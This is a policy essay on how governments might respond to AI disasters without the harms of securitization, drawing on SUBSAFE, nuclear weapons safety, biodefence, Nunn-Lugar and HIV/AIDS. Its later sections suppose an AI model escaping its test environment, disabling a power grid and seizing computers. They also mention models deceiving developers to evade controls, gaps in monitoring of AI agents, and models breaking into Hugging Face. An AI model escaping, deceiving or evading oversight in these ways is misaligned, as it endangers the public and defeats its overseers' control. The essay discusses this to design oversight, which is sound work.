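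### The loss of the *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but according to its testimony to Congress, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but ice had apparently blocked the air pipes.

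The Navy had already found defects in *Thresher*'s piping. About 3,000 of her pipe joints had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During her last overhaul, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found that 14 per cent were below standard. If the other joints were like the sample, more than 400 were bad, but the Navy still sent her to sea.

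Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy set up a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only keeping water out of the submarine and getting back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. The narrow scope makes very strict rules practical to enforce.

Before a submarine can operate without restrictions, the Navy must certify its design, materials, construction and testing. Inspectors rely on "objective quality evidence", the Navy's term for records that somebody else can check, such as a weld test form signed by the worker. If the record is missing, they cannot certify the work, however good the weld is. They also do not accept an estimate that a part will probably hold, because usually nobody can verify it. Later repairs to critical parts need new records, so certification continues for the submarine's whole life.

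The Navy divides authority among three offices. Programme managers look after cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides which designs are acceptable, and the managers must choose from those. A safety office checks that both follow the rules. Any of the three can stop a certification until a problem is resolved. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that when managers complain that the rules will make them miss their targets, they still have to follow them.

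Audit teams have 20 to 30 members, most of them from other shipyards and offices in the programme. They start by assuming the people they audit have followed the rules, then look for evidence. They also take useful ideas back to their own workplaces. Teams audit headquarters too, every two years.

Sullivan counts 16 US submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, while *Engineering a Safer World* lists 15. The only loss since then was USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified the submarine under SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, because it was short of submarines during the Cold War and had postponed the safety inspections to shorten an overhaul. Leveson thinks one of *Scorpion*'s own torpedoes probably exploded, and Sullivan says SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

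The pre-1963 figures make the improvement look larger than it was, because they include primitive early submarines and several losses during the Second World War. On Leveson's list, the Navy lost three submarines between 1946 and 1963, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about eight more by 2010, but it lost only one. Newer submarines would probably have been safer anyway, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In 2005 USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

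SUBSAFE made overhauls longer and some parts, such as seawater pipes, harder to obtain. It also needed constant attention. A review in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy, which had by then created a separate safety office, began auditing headquarters as well as individual submarines, and it corrected the problem without first losing another crew.

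### Why the Navy did better than NASA

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, after insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA with organisations that ran dangerous equipment more safely, including the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, and its reactor programme. The reactor programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident.

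At NASA, the shuttle programme controlled both its own engineering and much of its own safety oversight. One official held four overlapping safety jobs, so he was supposed to check himself. The Navy separated technical authority and its funding from programme management. SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, was relatively immune to budget pressure and rarely granted waivers, which are permissions to depart from a requirement. At any time, more than 3,000 of the shuttle's roughly 4,000 most critical components had waivers, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011).

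The Columbia board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that independently checks Air Force launches and has no schedule or budget to protect. Launches that it helped verify failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The two sets of launches may have used rockets of different ages and designs, so the checks probably do not explain the whole difference.

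A civilian agency could adopt all of these arrangements. But military agencies could sustain them more easily, because nobody in Congress or the Pentagon needed persuading that submarines mattered. NASA, by contrast, had to keep justifying the shuttle programme by flying more often.

### Bombs that crashed

In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft above Palomares, a village in southern Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs detonated on hitting the ground and scattered plutonium over the area. More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the cleanup, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. In January 1968 another bomber crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated.

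Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but an earlier one probably came closer to doing so. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. One of them went through much of its normal arming sequence as it fell, and a single switch in the "safe" position prevented it from exploding. The bomb had a yield of about four megatons, more than 200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

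The United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air in 1968. That March, a Pentagon official set limits on the chance that a malfunction would make a warhead explode: one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in a crash or fire.

In 1972 engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, developed an electrical system to meet these limits. It encloses the parts that fire the weapon in a sealed region, with two switches called strong links that keep electricity out. One closes only when an operator sends a particular code, and the other only when the weapon moves as it would in flight. A third component, the weak link, breaks in a fire before the strong links can fail, so the weapon cannot detonate. Tests showed that a strong link would fail less than once in a thousand accidents. Two together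 should therefore meet the limit of one in a million, as long as the same accident does not break both.

The laboratories also developed insensitive high explosive, which is very unlikely to detonate in a crash or fire and scatter plutonium. But it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional high explosive, so a warhead that uses it is larger and heavier.

Other devices guarded against deliberate misuse. From the early 1960s, Sandia developed coded locks called permissive action links, which stop anyone without the code from arming a weapon. The locks were for bombs in Europe, where allied troops had access to the weapons.

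### Why the commands resisted

Commanders feared that a safety device might stop a weapon from working when they needed it. Safer warheads could also reduce a missile's range or destructive power. In 1983 the Navy had to choose an explosive for the warhead of its new Trident II missile. Using an insensitive explosive, which is less likely to detonate in an accident, would have meant cutting the missile's range by about 10 per cent, carrying seven warheads instead of eight, or making each explosion somewhat smaller. The Navy chose the conventional explosive, partly because its missiles were kept in isolated places where an accident would threaten fewer people.

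Pride also played a part in how Air Force officers responded to safety devices. William Stevens, an engineer who worked on weapon safety for about 30 years, recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) that Sandia staff called one device a "goofproofer", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtains formerly secret documents, published the history with an analysis.

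In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the government that seven types of bomb and missile carried by aircraft needed refitting or retirement. Stevens described the response as "mostly delaying actions". Sandia engineers took a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to briefings to show how the parts behaved in a fire. Some defence officials were angry because they saw this as an attack on how they managed the weapons.

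The engineers needed outside help. Senator John Glenn took an interest in 1989, the laboratory directors testified to Congress, and in 1990 *The Washington Post* reported the dangers. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney then removed one of the most worrying missiles, the short-range SRAM-A, from bombers on alert. Stevens had tried to keep his history at the lowest level of classification so that more specialists could read it, but the Energy Department classified it more strictly.

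In December 1990 a panel of physicists led by Sidney Drell reported to Congress on the safety of American nuclear weapons (House Armed Services Committee, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, 1990). At the start of that year, only 52 per cent of the weapons had the modern electrical system and only 25 per cent had insensitive explosive. In 1973 engineers had identified ways to make existing weapons safer, but the government did not begin modifying them until 1984. It had given new weapons priority over repairing old ones. Computer models had also recently shown that an accidental nuclear explosion was more likely for some warheads than experts had thought.

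The Drell panel blamed how the government organised safety reviews. The armed service that used a weapon chaired the two main groups that reviewed it, and most members usually reported to that service. An officer who raised an objection might damage his own career. The panel recommended separate teams that would look for faults and could take disputes directly to the secretaries of defence and energy. It also wanted those who said a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof.

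Safety did improve. The Air Force had 25 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and January 1968, but the Drell panel found that no American weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since the airborne alert ended. The new electrical system cannot have caused that change, because the first bomb to use it entered service in 1977. Keeping armed bombers on the ground probably did more to reduce accidents, while better designs made the remaining accidents less likely to become catastrophes. In a report to Congress, *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder calls the weapons' nuclear safety record perfect, but the Goldsboro accident suggests luck contributed to it.

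Retiring older nuclear weapons solved much of the remaining safety problem. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, from a group critical of the weapons laboratories, says that most of the Drell panel's concerns had gone away, partly because of these retirements. The end of the Cold War made the retirements possible by reducing the demand for weapons.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Because the letters arrived just after the September 11 attacks, many people assumed that foreign terrorists had sent them.

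The government responded with money and new powers. Spending on biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health rose from roughly $50 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs that had no commercial market. Laboratories holding the most dangerous pathogens had to register with the government, and the FBI screened the people who would handle them.

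The rules let officials stop work, as SUBSAFE's inspectors could. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered Texas A&M University to stop its work on dangerous pathogens after the university failed to report that a worker had caught one of them. BioShield also paid for a safer smallpox vaccine, which doctors used during the 2022 mpox outbreak. It had less success with anthrax, and in 2006 the government cancelled an $877 million contract for a new vaccine after the manufacturer missed a deadline.

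The money also increased the number of places where an accident could happen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest safety level rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. No agency was responsible for deciding how many the country needed. In 2014 the CDC may have exposed more than 70 of its staff to live anthrax. The following year the Army discovered that it had been sending live spores, believing them dead, to more than 80 laboratories. Nobody is known to have become ill in either incident.

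In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed a letter complaining that biodefence was drawing research money away from germs that caused much more illness. Fear of prosecution may also have discouraged researchers from reporting mistakes. Thomas Butler, a plague researcher in Texas, told his university in 2003 that samples were missing, and the FBI arrested him. A jury acquitted him of most charges concerning the plague samples but convicted him of improperly shipping some to Tanzania and of financial offences, and he went to prison.

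Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, killed himself in 2008 as the FBI was preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the defence programme. The response gave thousands more people access to such material. The background checks were a sensible answer to the danger of an insider attack, although Ivins already held a security clearance.

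Nobody can say with much confidence whether the spending that followed the 2001 anthrax attack made the United States safer. The country has had no deadly anthrax attack since, but it had none before 2001 either, so twenty years without one are weak evidence of what the spending achieved.

### Paying for a rival's safety

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across four new countries, and many of the people guarding them were unpaid. American officials worried that someone might steal or sell a weapon. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons.

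The programme continued at roughly that level each year for about two decades. It paid for stronger railway wagons to carry warheads, better fences and alarms at storage sites, and the cutting up of missiles and submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. By the early 2010s the programme counted more than 7,600 strategic warheads deactivated and more than 900 long-range missiles destroyed. It also helped dismantle an anthrax factory in Kazakhstan, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme that the Biological Weapons Convention had failed to stop.

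These large numbers are an unreliable measure of safety. "Deactivated" usually meant that workers had taken a warhead off its missile, and Russia kept some of those warheads. Arms control treaties would have required it to destroy many of the missiles anyway. Nobody has confirmed the theft of a complete nuclear weapon, though smugglers obtained small amounts of bomb material in the 1990s. The programme probably helped prevent worse, but Russian guards and officials also deserve credit.

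American critics objected that the money freed Russia to spend more on new weapons. Some of it was also wasted. The Pentagon spent almost $100 million on a plant to dispose of rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel for commercial space launches. Russia also kept American inspectors out of its most sensitive sites. Most of the joint work in Russia ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

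Nunn and Lugar used the language of national security, and the money came from the defence budget. But they described the main danger as loss of control over Soviet weapons, which both governments feared, rather than an attack by the other side, so Russia could cooperate without admitting that it was a threat. An AI equivalent might be for one country to pay for better protection of another's model weights, though a government would be very reluctant to show a rival how it protects its own.

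### A disease before the Security Council

In January 2000 the UN Security Council discussed HIV/AIDS, the first time it had debated a health issue as a threat to international peace. US Vice President Al Gore led the meeting. Speakers warned that the disease was killing soldiers, teachers and officials, and that some African states might collapse. In July the Council passed a resolution encouraging voluntary testing and counselling for peacekeepers.

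Money for AIDS in poorer countries rose from about $1.6 billion in 2001 to about $10 billion in 2007. The number of people there receiving modern treatment rose from about 400,000 in 2003 to about 4 million in 2008. Worldwide AIDS deaths fell from about 2 million in 2004 to fewer than 700,000 in 2022. These are the largest gains in lives saved of the five cases, but security attention may have had little to do with them. President George W. Bush called his $15 billion AIDS programme "a work of mercy" when he announced it in 2003. Campaigners and Indian manufacturers had helped bring the price of treatment down from about $10,000 a year per patient to a few hundred dollars.

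Stefan Elbe (2006), in *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?*, accepted that the language of security could raise awareness and money but listed four dangers. Military and intelligence agencies might gain influence over the response and override the rights of people with HIV. Governments might give money only where it served their own national interest. They might also treat soldiers and officials first, because the security of the state depended on them. Finally, describing the disease as an overwhelming threat could make people fear those who had it, when health workers were trying to persuade the public that people with HIV could live normal lives. Elbe thought this left scholars and officials with an ethical dilemma, since refusing to use the language of security might also lead to deaths.

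There is some evidence for Elbe's concerns. The Council's resolution dealt with peacekeepers, although most people with HIV were civilians. Many armies rejected recruits with the virus, and in 2008 a South African court struck down a blanket military ban. But armies had introduced such rules before 2000, and the largest treatment programmes did reach civilians. Many of the predictions of collapsing armies and states that had justified the Council's attention also proved wrong. Strong patients' groups may have prevented some of the harms that Elbe said the language of security made possible, but people harmed by an AI system would have no such groups ready to defend them.

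### What the cases had in common

SUBSAFE is the only case in which security attention brought a large safety gain that is clear in the accident record and came mainly from better safety work. It differed from the other cases in three ways: the agency bore the losses itself, an independent office could stop the work, and the programme existed to prevent accidents.

| Case | Who was most at risk | Could an independent body stop work? | Main aim |
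|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | The Navy's own crews | Yes | Preventing accidents |
| American nuclear weapons | Aircrews and nearby civilians | No | Readiness, then safety |
| Biodefence | Laboratory staff and the public | Partly, through the pathogen rules | Defence against attack |
| Former Soviet weapons | People in many countries | No | Preventing theft and spread |
| HIV/AIDS | Patients | No | Saving lives and keeping states stable |

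These conditions were weak for nuclear weapons. Air Force crews died in the crashes, but a nuclear accident would have killed mainly civilians, and the services that wanted the weapons ready controlled the safety reviews. Engineers had a solution by 1972, but it took many years to reach most weapons. These conditions are not the only route to safety, however. The Nunn-Lugar program succeeded even though no outside body could stop anything, because the United States was paying and Russia wanted the help.

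The choice of cases makes security agencies look better than they are. People study SUBSAFE because it worked, and writers on safety have long drawn lessons from organisations with good records. Dulac and colleagues criticise such research on aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where safety was either the main purpose or easy to put first, and staff understood almost everything technical about their work. Researchers had watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather. Dulac and colleagues argue that safety gives way to the mission in wartime, though they found no statistics to compare accident rates.

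Outsiders usually learn less about secret programmes that fail than about those that succeed. The failures are less famous, but they are easy to find. The Soviet ministry that built nuclear weapons also ran the reactor programme that hid the faults in the RBMK, the reactor type used at Chernobyl. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for American warheads, over illegal handling of hazardous waste. Its operator later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

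Civilian industries have also become very safe without help from security agencies. No American passenger airliner had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, when an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet over Washington. SUBSAFE is at most evidence that a military agency can run a strict safety programme, not that it would do better than a good civilian one.

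### How far does AI meet these conditions?

An AI disaster would probably kill people outside the agencies responsible for preventing it. If a hacked hospital system gave patients the wrong drugs, the NSA would lose none of its own staff. The armed forces would have more reason to care about AI that controlled their own weapons, because soldiers would die if it failed. Companies do not usually lose employees when their models cause harm. Courts could make them pay for the damage, but that gives them less reason to be careful than a submariner has when inspecting his own boat.

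Nobody in the United States can stop unsafe work on AI the way SUBSAFE can stop unsafe work on submarines. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it had no published safety standard to enforce. Government reviews of new models are voluntary, and the auditors that six companies have promised to hire will work for those companies. METR and Redwood Research found serious gaps in how OpenAI monitored its AI agents but could only report them, whereas a SUBSAFE inspector who found comparable gaps in a submarine's records could have kept it in port.

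Most American measures have also targeted attackers, so they resemble biodefence after 2001 more than SUBSAFE. They could improve defences while more companies and government laboratories acquired dangerous models, and any of those organisations might have a leak or an accident.

AI developers also lack the kind of technical knowledge that SUBSAFE depended on. Engineers know what a sound weld looks like and can test one without breaking it, but nobody has a test that proves an AI model will not deceive its operators. In this respect, advanced AI is more like the space shuttle than an aircraft carrier. Dulac and colleagues contrast carrier crews, who understood their equipment thoroughly, with shuttle engineers, who never fully understood why foam kept falling off.

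Parts of SUBSAFE could still work for AI, because inspectors can check what people did even when they can't predict what a model will do. Developers could be required to keep signed records of which tests they ran, who saw the results and whether they had monitored every training run. METR and Redwood Research found that, when their inspection began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. A simple record would have exposed the gap. Such records would not prove that a model was safe, but an independent office could refuse to approve a release without them.

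An agency that took over AI development after an attack would find it difficult to delay new systems for safety inspections. The Navy already had a submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, when it sent *Scorpion* to sea without the required inspections, because it wanted more submarines available against the Soviet Union. A government that believed an enemy had just used AI to kill its citizens would also want new systems quickly, and would be reluctant to wait another month for tests while the enemy was still active.

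## How could a country respond to an AI disaster without the harms of securitization?

A country could avoid much of the harm by deciding before a disaster which emergency measures it will allow, who may order them and when they must end. A government whose hospitals are losing power can't always wait for a hearing, so Ole Wæver's general preference for ordinary politics is little help. The United States has made little progress on such rules. By mid-September 2026, the House of Representatives had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer.

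### When is an emergency justified?

Floyd, the political theorist who has proposed moral conditions for securitization, calls the preference for desecuritization "impractical in the face of real threats". A deadly, fast-spreading disease, for example, may justify measures that most people would reject in normal times. Floyd adapted these conditions from just war theory, a centuries-old set of ideas about when it is right to go to war, how to fight and how to stop. Wæver had also modelled security on war, but Floyd drew on the comparison for the idea that people can set limits on something they will sometimes do anyway.

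In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd sets out a theory under which a government may start emergency measures only if five conditions hold. First, there must be a real danger, likely enough to matter, to the survival or essential character of a society, an ecosystem, a species or individual people. Second, whatever the government protects must be worth protecting, which depends on whether it serves basic human needs. Third, officials must sincerely intend to protect it. Fourth, the expected good must outweigh the expected harm, counting only the good of removing the danger. Fifth, emergency measures must have a better chance of working than less harmful alternatives.

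During the emergency, officials should target only the danger that prompted it and choose the effective measures that risk the least harm. The measures must also do less harm to the people they protect than ending the emergency would. *The Morality of Security*, Floyd's book on the theory, adds that officials must respect core human rights, including the right to life and freedom from torture and arbitrary detention.

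An emergency has to end when the danger has gone, or at once if it was unjustified from the start. Floyd thinks officials should ideally announce the end publicly, drop the measures immediately and repair the damage, so that the emergency doesn't return. An announcement may keep people talking about the danger, but it also lets parliaments and courts hold officials to their word. Floyd (2019), in *Just Termination of Securitization*, also asks who has the duty to end an emergency, since the officials who gained power from it may not do so voluntarily.

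Meeting the conditions permits an emergency but does not require one. However, Floyd thinks a government has a duty to act if ordinary politics has failed to remove the danger. She develops that idea in a later book, the subject of the conference discussion *Author meets critics* (BISA, 2024).

Floyd differs from Wæver mainly in requiring someone to judge whether the threat is real. Wæver leaves that question to others, but Floyd holds that only a real threat can justify breaking rules. She accepts that her standard is so strict that perhaps no securitization has ever met it.

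The criminologist Ian Loader, replying to Floyd, doubts that officials would use Floyd's conditions. He argues that people who are securitizing an issue often deny it, and that weighing evidence and comparing alternatives takes time, which officials declaring an emergency claim not to have. Loader also thinks Floyd pays too little attention to ordinary politics, which needs to be strong enough to deal with dangers without emergencies. Brown (2025), in *The duty to secure and the Just war*, argues that the analytical version of just war theory Floyd uses limits where her ideas apply.

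Loader is probably right that a cabinet won't stop to debate proportionality on the first night after a disaster, while people are freezing. But a government can settle many of the questions beforehand, such as which powers do the least damage and who must review them a week later.

### One blackout, two causes

Floyd's conditions lead to different conclusions about the regional blackout depending on its cause. In one version, hackers working for a hostile government used the AI model to shut down the electricity network. In the other, the model copied itself out of its developer's test environment and, without anyone ordering an attack, disabled the network while taking over computers to run on.

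Floyd distinguishes threats that an aggressor intends, threats that someone causes without meaning harm, and threats with no human cause, such as floods. The hackers' attack is intended, while the escape is closer to a harm the developer caused without meaning to.

After the foreign attack, several hundred deaths would not by themselves justify emergency measures, because Floyd's first condition requires a danger that still exists. If the network's operator has repaired the flaw and the AI company has cut the hackers off, the remaining danger may be small enough for ordinary police work and regulation. If spies find the same hackers inside other networks, the case for emergency measures is much stronger. The government could then justify disconnecting suspect equipment without a hearing and keeping secret how it traced the hackers.

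The emergency could not justify everything a frightened cabinet might want. Hiding the flaw from other electricity companies would endanger the customers the emergency was meant to protect. Barring every foreign employee from AI laboratories would affect far more people than the hackers. Officials could count a bigger AI lead over the hostile country as a benefit only if it protected people from this danger, so a crash programme to build stronger AI would need a separate justification.

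The escaped model may justify faster and more intrusive measures in the first days, because copies could still be spreading and nobody would know how many there were. Ordering data centres to shut down machines before a court has looked at the evidence might be the least harmful measure that works. Secrecy is harder to defend here, since network operators in every country need to know what a copy looks like. The exception is information about how investigators find the model, because a model with internet access might read what they publish. Measures against foreigners would achieve nothing, and foreign governments' help would be essential.

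Officials' motives need more scrutiny after an escape too. If the armed forces already rely on models from the company whose model escaped, officials have a reason to play down the fault and call the escape an attack.

The two emergencies would also end differently. A hostile government can stop, and police can arrest hackers. But nobody could prove that the last copy of an escaped model was gone, so a rule that the danger must disappear could keep the emergency in force forever. Hobson and Corry fear this of all security policy made in humanity's name. Floyd's wording could avoid this because it requires the danger to be probable enough. Once a surviving copy is no more alarming than ordinary malicious software, cyber defence staff can remove it as routine work.

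In the example, investigators can't tell for months whether a foreign government was involved, and in a real case they might also not know at first whether anyone intended the blackout. A sensible government would start by cutting off the model's access to the network, saving the computer records, warning other electricity companies and repairing the flaw, because these measures are right whether or not the blackout was deliberate. Retaliation and restrictions on foreigners make sense only after an attack, so they should wait for evidence of one.

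### Laws that exist before the disaster and end after it

Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects security agencies to gain power over AI whatever critics do. He would therefore have intelligence agencies share that power with civilian ones, the president with Congress, and the government with outside experts. He wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, even an imperfect one, because laws written in a panic tend to give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did.

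A law passed before a disaster could let an official suspend one named model for, say, 14 days, on written evidence and with a quick appeal to a judge. The government could then cut off the attackers on the first night of the blackout without stretching export rules as it did in June. But a power written for emergencies can be used for other purposes. Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977 to narrow what presidents could do in an emergency, and in 2025 Trump used it to put tariffs on goods from most of the world. Still, Commerce Secretary Lutnick acted in June even without a suitable law, and a narrow power would at least have given Anthropic a quick appeal.

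Expiry dates address the ratchet effect. Every emergency order after the blackout could lapse after 30 days unless Congress voted to keep it, so its defenders would have to justify it again once power was back and investigators knew more. But legislators rarely want to risk ending a security measure just before the next attack. The PATRIOT Act section behind the collection of phone records was due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept extending it until 2020. An expiry date is an even weaker limit if the president can renew an emergency alone. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than four decades later.

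A fixed end date also fits Floyd's rule badly, because the danger may end before or after it. Thirty days might be too short to hunt down copies of an escaped model and far too long for an order that was a mistake. A better law would combine an end date with a duty to give up the powers earlier if the evidence changes, and would make Congress vote on renewing each power separately.

### A civilian agency and an investigation board

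Intelligence agencies may take charge after an AI disaster simply because they have people ready. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government decide beforehand which department does what. It also proposes an emergency unit for AI, a hotline with trained staff, inspectors inside AI companies and regular drills. In the first weeks after the blackout, a civilian agency with this preparation could preserve the evidence, lead the technical work and ask the intelligence agencies for specific help, such as tracing the attackers.

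Rasser proposes that Congress create an AI security review agency with legal powers designed for emergencies, a proper budget and protection against control by the companies it oversees. The agency would apply the same process to every developer of comparably risky models. Allied countries could eventually recognise each other's reviews.

One objection is that companies or politicians would take over the agency. Rasser replies that this has already happened without one, since in June an unverified claim from one company determined whether the public could use another company's product. That shows the present arrangement is bad, but not that the new agency would be better, because companies and politicians would gain more from controlling an agency that can suspend any model in the country than from an informal telephone call to the Treasury.

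Civilian status is no guarantee either, since the Commerce Department is civilian and it sent the June letter. Rasser's agency would differ in having a published procedure, which a court could compare with what the agency did. The recent history of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is somewhat encouraging. It seemed close to abolition in 2025, but Leicht notes that even frightened officials came back to it because it was good at testing.

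He also mentions the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a model for finding out what went wrong. The board is an independent body that investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. It can demand documents and testimony, but it can't write rules or punish anyone, and courts may not use its reports to decide who pays damages. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month. The transport department has 90 days to answer its recommendations.

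An AI board with these powers would protect the country against officials who hide their own mistakes or settle on an enemy too soon. Its most urgent job after the blackout would be to stop companies from deleting or changing anything. A developer trying to fix a faulty model can retrain it within days and destroy the evidence, whereas aircraft wreckage stays as it is.

Such a board would be weakest when the cause was in doubt. In July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing 230 people, and many officials suspected a bomb or a missile. The FBI ran a criminal investigation alongside the NTSB's for 16 months, and federal prosecutors at first stopped the NTSB from interviewing witnesses. In 2000 the NTSB concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank, probably because of a short circuit. American law now gives the FBI priority if the attorney general finds that a crime may have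 caused an accident, though the NTSB can continue its own investigation. An AI disaster would almost always raise suspicion of a crime, so a law creating an AI board would have to guarantee it copies of the technical evidence even while the FBI or the NSA was in charge.

### Checking what officials keep secret

Outside evaluators with security clearances could test a claim that the public can't see. If they had existed in June, the government could have given them Amazon's finding and both Anthropic models on the Friday and had a second opinion by Monday. After the blackout, they could check whether the model had done what investigators believed. Leicht adds a political reason to build up such groups now. Intelligence agencies will argue that only they have the skill and secure buildings to examine dangerous models, and that argument fails if outsiders do it better than the NSA.

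The government would decide who got a security clearance and could revoke it, as it did with Oppenheimer. An evaluator that depends on companies for its fees would instead be vulnerable to pressure from them. The Federation of American Scientists prefers federally funded research centres and would leave the final decision about each model with government agencies. Several cleared groups with different sources of money would be harder to silence than one, but they would all need access, and an agency could refuse it after an attack.

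Publishing versions of secret findings would help people without clearance. Within two weeks of the blackout, the government could issue a summary for other electricity companies of which fault the attackers had used, which systems shared it and what to repair, leaving out the attackers' code and the spies' sources. The Federation of American Scientists makes a related proposal for the June executive order. It wants the government's civilian standards agency to publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get new models early, so that a hospital or a small bank can see whether it qualifies.

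Officials who write a public summary of secret findings can leave out whatever embarrasses them. In March 2023 Congress unanimously passed a law that gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to declassify what they knew about a possible link between a Wuhan laboratory and COVID-19. That June they published ten pages, and some of the law's sponsors complained that the agencies had held back too much. Evaluators with security clearances could compare a summary with the secret original and state publicly whether it was misleading, without revealing what was missing.

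All of this depends on someone inside knowing about a problem and being willing to report it. In one of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, a company uses a new model to automate its own research, and a few employees fear that it is becoming dangerous. They could warn the government, but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. After a disaster, the same people might know that managers had ignored a test result or that an official's public account was false. A law could give them a safe way to report to an inspector or a congressional committee, and forbid employers to fire them for reporting or make them sign away the right to do so.

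A government fighting an attacker can reasonably worry about leaks, since an employee may not realise which details would help the enemy. Letting employees report concerns confidentially to people with clearances addresses most of that worry. Retaliation is harder to prevent. American courts generally refuse to second-guess clearance decisions, so an agency could punish a researcher by revoking her clearance and saying it no longer trusted her judgment.

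### The bills in Congress

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with sponsors from both parties on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. They would have to publish information about their models, plan for serious risks, hire independent auditors and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

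A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive reports and license outside evaluators. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Democratic sponsor of the bill, defines a "critical safety incident" as stolen or improperly accessed model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. This definition covers more than the June executive order, which deals only with hacking ability.

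The FRONTIER Act is a good example of legislating before a disaster, but it has gaps as a plan for one. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, so they would be unfinished if a disaster happened soon after the bill passed. The version introduced in July lets anyone report an incident confidentially, but it omits the whistleblower protection that was in an earlier draft, so an employee could be fired for reporting a danger. The bill would also override state AI laws, including ones in California, New York and Illinois, which would remove a backup if the federal rules proved weak.

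The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July version won over some sceptics of the draft, including Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI companies. Purser called the revised bill the strongest safety proposal so far, in comments that Capitol Releases reproduced.

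Other members of Congress responded more directly to the Hugging Face incident. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add rules to the FRONTIER Act on containing models during tests, which would fill a gap in the June order (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A "kill switch" bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). That would give a firm legal basis to the kind of action Lutnick took by letter. Under Floyd's conditions, any shutdown or restriction would need to be limited to the model that caused the danger and to end when the danger did.

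In June the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill to create a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department within 60 days of becoming law. Having its own statute would make the new centre harder for a commerce secretary to rename or close than the existing CAISI. The American AI Security Act, proposed on 18 September, would impose mandatory requirements, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

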